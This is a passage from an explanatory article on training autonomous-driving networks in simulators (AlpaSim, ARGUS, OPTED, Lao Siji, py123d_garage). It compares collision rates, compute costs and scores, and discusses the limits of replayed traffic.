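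On the other 337 scenes, the network caused a collision in 8.9% of runs. The best of three earlier networks trained only by imitation did so in 27.0%, but the better comparison is with the same network after further training by imitation alone, which did so in 22.9%. With further training by reinforcement learning alone, the network caused a collision in 14.3% of runs and strayed farther from the human's path. The best mixture used four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation.

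These gains are large, but they were measured in the same kind of scene that the network trained in. Other road users replayed their recorded movements in both training and testing, so the network's safety could have improved less around people who react to it. Gao and colleagues also say that pedestrians, unrecorded views and dark scenes still render poorly.

Lim and colleagues reduced the rendering in AlpaSim by updating the car's driving decisions twice a second instead of ten times. They ran 48 simulations in parallel on eight H100s and trained only about 0.5 million added parameters, leaving the original 48 million unchanged. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 15 metres between decisions, so this training is poorly suited to emergencies. *GaussGym*, a 2025 simulator for legged robots, avoids that compromise by updating the robot's control 50 times a second and the camera image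 ten times.

### Practising where images cost little

Other projects do most of the practice without realistic images. *OPTED* trains a teacher program by reinforcement learning in a simulator that supplies object positions and a map. The camera-based network then drives in AlpaSim, and the teacher shows it how to continue from each position it reaches. In the experiment without images, this method reached 95% of the target score after 6,800 runs instead of 6.2 million.

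With images, two passes through the training scenes took 17 hours on eight H100s for VaVAM, a camera-based model. Its AlpaSim score rose from 3.9% to 37.1%. A second model, LTFv6, improved from 26.5% to 41.8%, but the share of runs in which it caused a collision also rose, from 10.2% to 23.4%. Da Col and colleagues point out that LTFv6 drove farther in each scene, so the distance between collisions stayed about the same.

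In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) went further by training their network on crude drawings. Their simulator paints roads, vehicles and traffic lights in flat colours, at 96 by 54 pixels, as seen from the car's cameras. Copies of one network drove every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian for about 60 billion steps of 0.3 seconds, or 5 million hours of driving, in 2,100 processor-hours. At the speed Da Col and colleagues measured in AlpaSim, the same amount of driving would take roughly 30 million processor-hours.

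To make the network work with real cameras, Yin and colleagues replaced the part that reads the drawings with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained this part on 25 hours of reconstructed camera views, each paired with a drawing of the same scene, and left the driving part unchanged. The modified network scored 84.2% in AlpaSim, 95% of the original's score with drawings. When they repeated the procedure with a network that had learned from exact object positions, it kept only 66% of its original score. The drawings leave out whatever a camera couldn't see, so a network trained on them doesn't learn to rely on hidden objects, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

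The experiment also shows how a network can adapt to a simulator's faults. Before any practice with recorded traffic, the version that used drawings scored 61.1%. Yin and colleagues attribute this score partly to replayed cars that don't slow down and so hit a cautious car from behind. Further practice among replayed cars raised the score to 89.3%, but the score in HUGSIM fell from 75.7 to 71.2. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the system with a car's own cameras.

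### Lao Siji and py123d_garage

Two systems from November 2026 needed much less computing. One of them, *Lao Siji*, starts from openpilot, whose vision network had already been trained on real driving, and trains only 5% of the parameters. The software drives in AlpaSim, a program with access to the map calculates how to steer back from each position the car reaches, and the software then trains on these corrections. Five rounds of driving and training took about 36 processor-hours in total, and the last training run took only one.

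The other system, py123d_garage, comes from the research group KE:SAI. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes training it on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in under a day on eight H100s. It learned by imitation alone, although about seven of those hours were scenes from AlpaSim. But *Lao Siji* lists it among the systems trained in closed loop. KE:SAI's description is probably right for the released version, since the group built the system.

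| System | Way of learning | Computing | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM with *OPTED* | Teacher corrects the network in AlpaSim | 17 hours on 8 H100s | 37.1% |
| py123d_garage | Imitation of recorded driving | Under a day on 8 H100s | 77.4% |
| *ARGUS* | Practice on drawings, then matching to camera views | 2,100 A100-hours and 112 H100-hours | 84.2% |
| *Lao Siji* | Map program corrects the steering in AlpaSim | About 36 hours on one RTX 6000D | 90.7% |

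The scores come from different research groups and partly different scenes, so small differences between rows mean little. The computing figures leave out earlier computation, such as the original training of openpilot and VaVAM.

Openpilot itself scored 37.7% with the same speed controls. Training on human recordings raised this to 76.6%, and the rounds of driving in AlpaSim produced the rest of the gain. The researchers used the 433 test scenes to choose between versions, which favours their system, but the system also came third in NVIDIA's challenge on private scenes. In HUGSIM, where it had not been trained, its score rose from 0.182 to 0.460, about level with py123d_garage at 0.457.

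Much of *Lao Siji*'s lead over py123d_garage in AlpaSim comes from a hand-written rule that limits its speed using openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead. When the simulator followed its planned path directly, without the added speed controls, *Lao Siji* scored 78.5%, about the same as py123d_garage. Removing only this rule and two minor ones raised front collisions from 15 to 76.

Training in AlpaSim improved steering but not braking. The number of scenes with front collisions stayed at 15 of 433 throughout the five rounds, and the number with front collisions involving pedestrians near the car's path stayed at five or six. The software never learned to slow down, partly because the replayed traffic can't respond sensibly when the car brakes.
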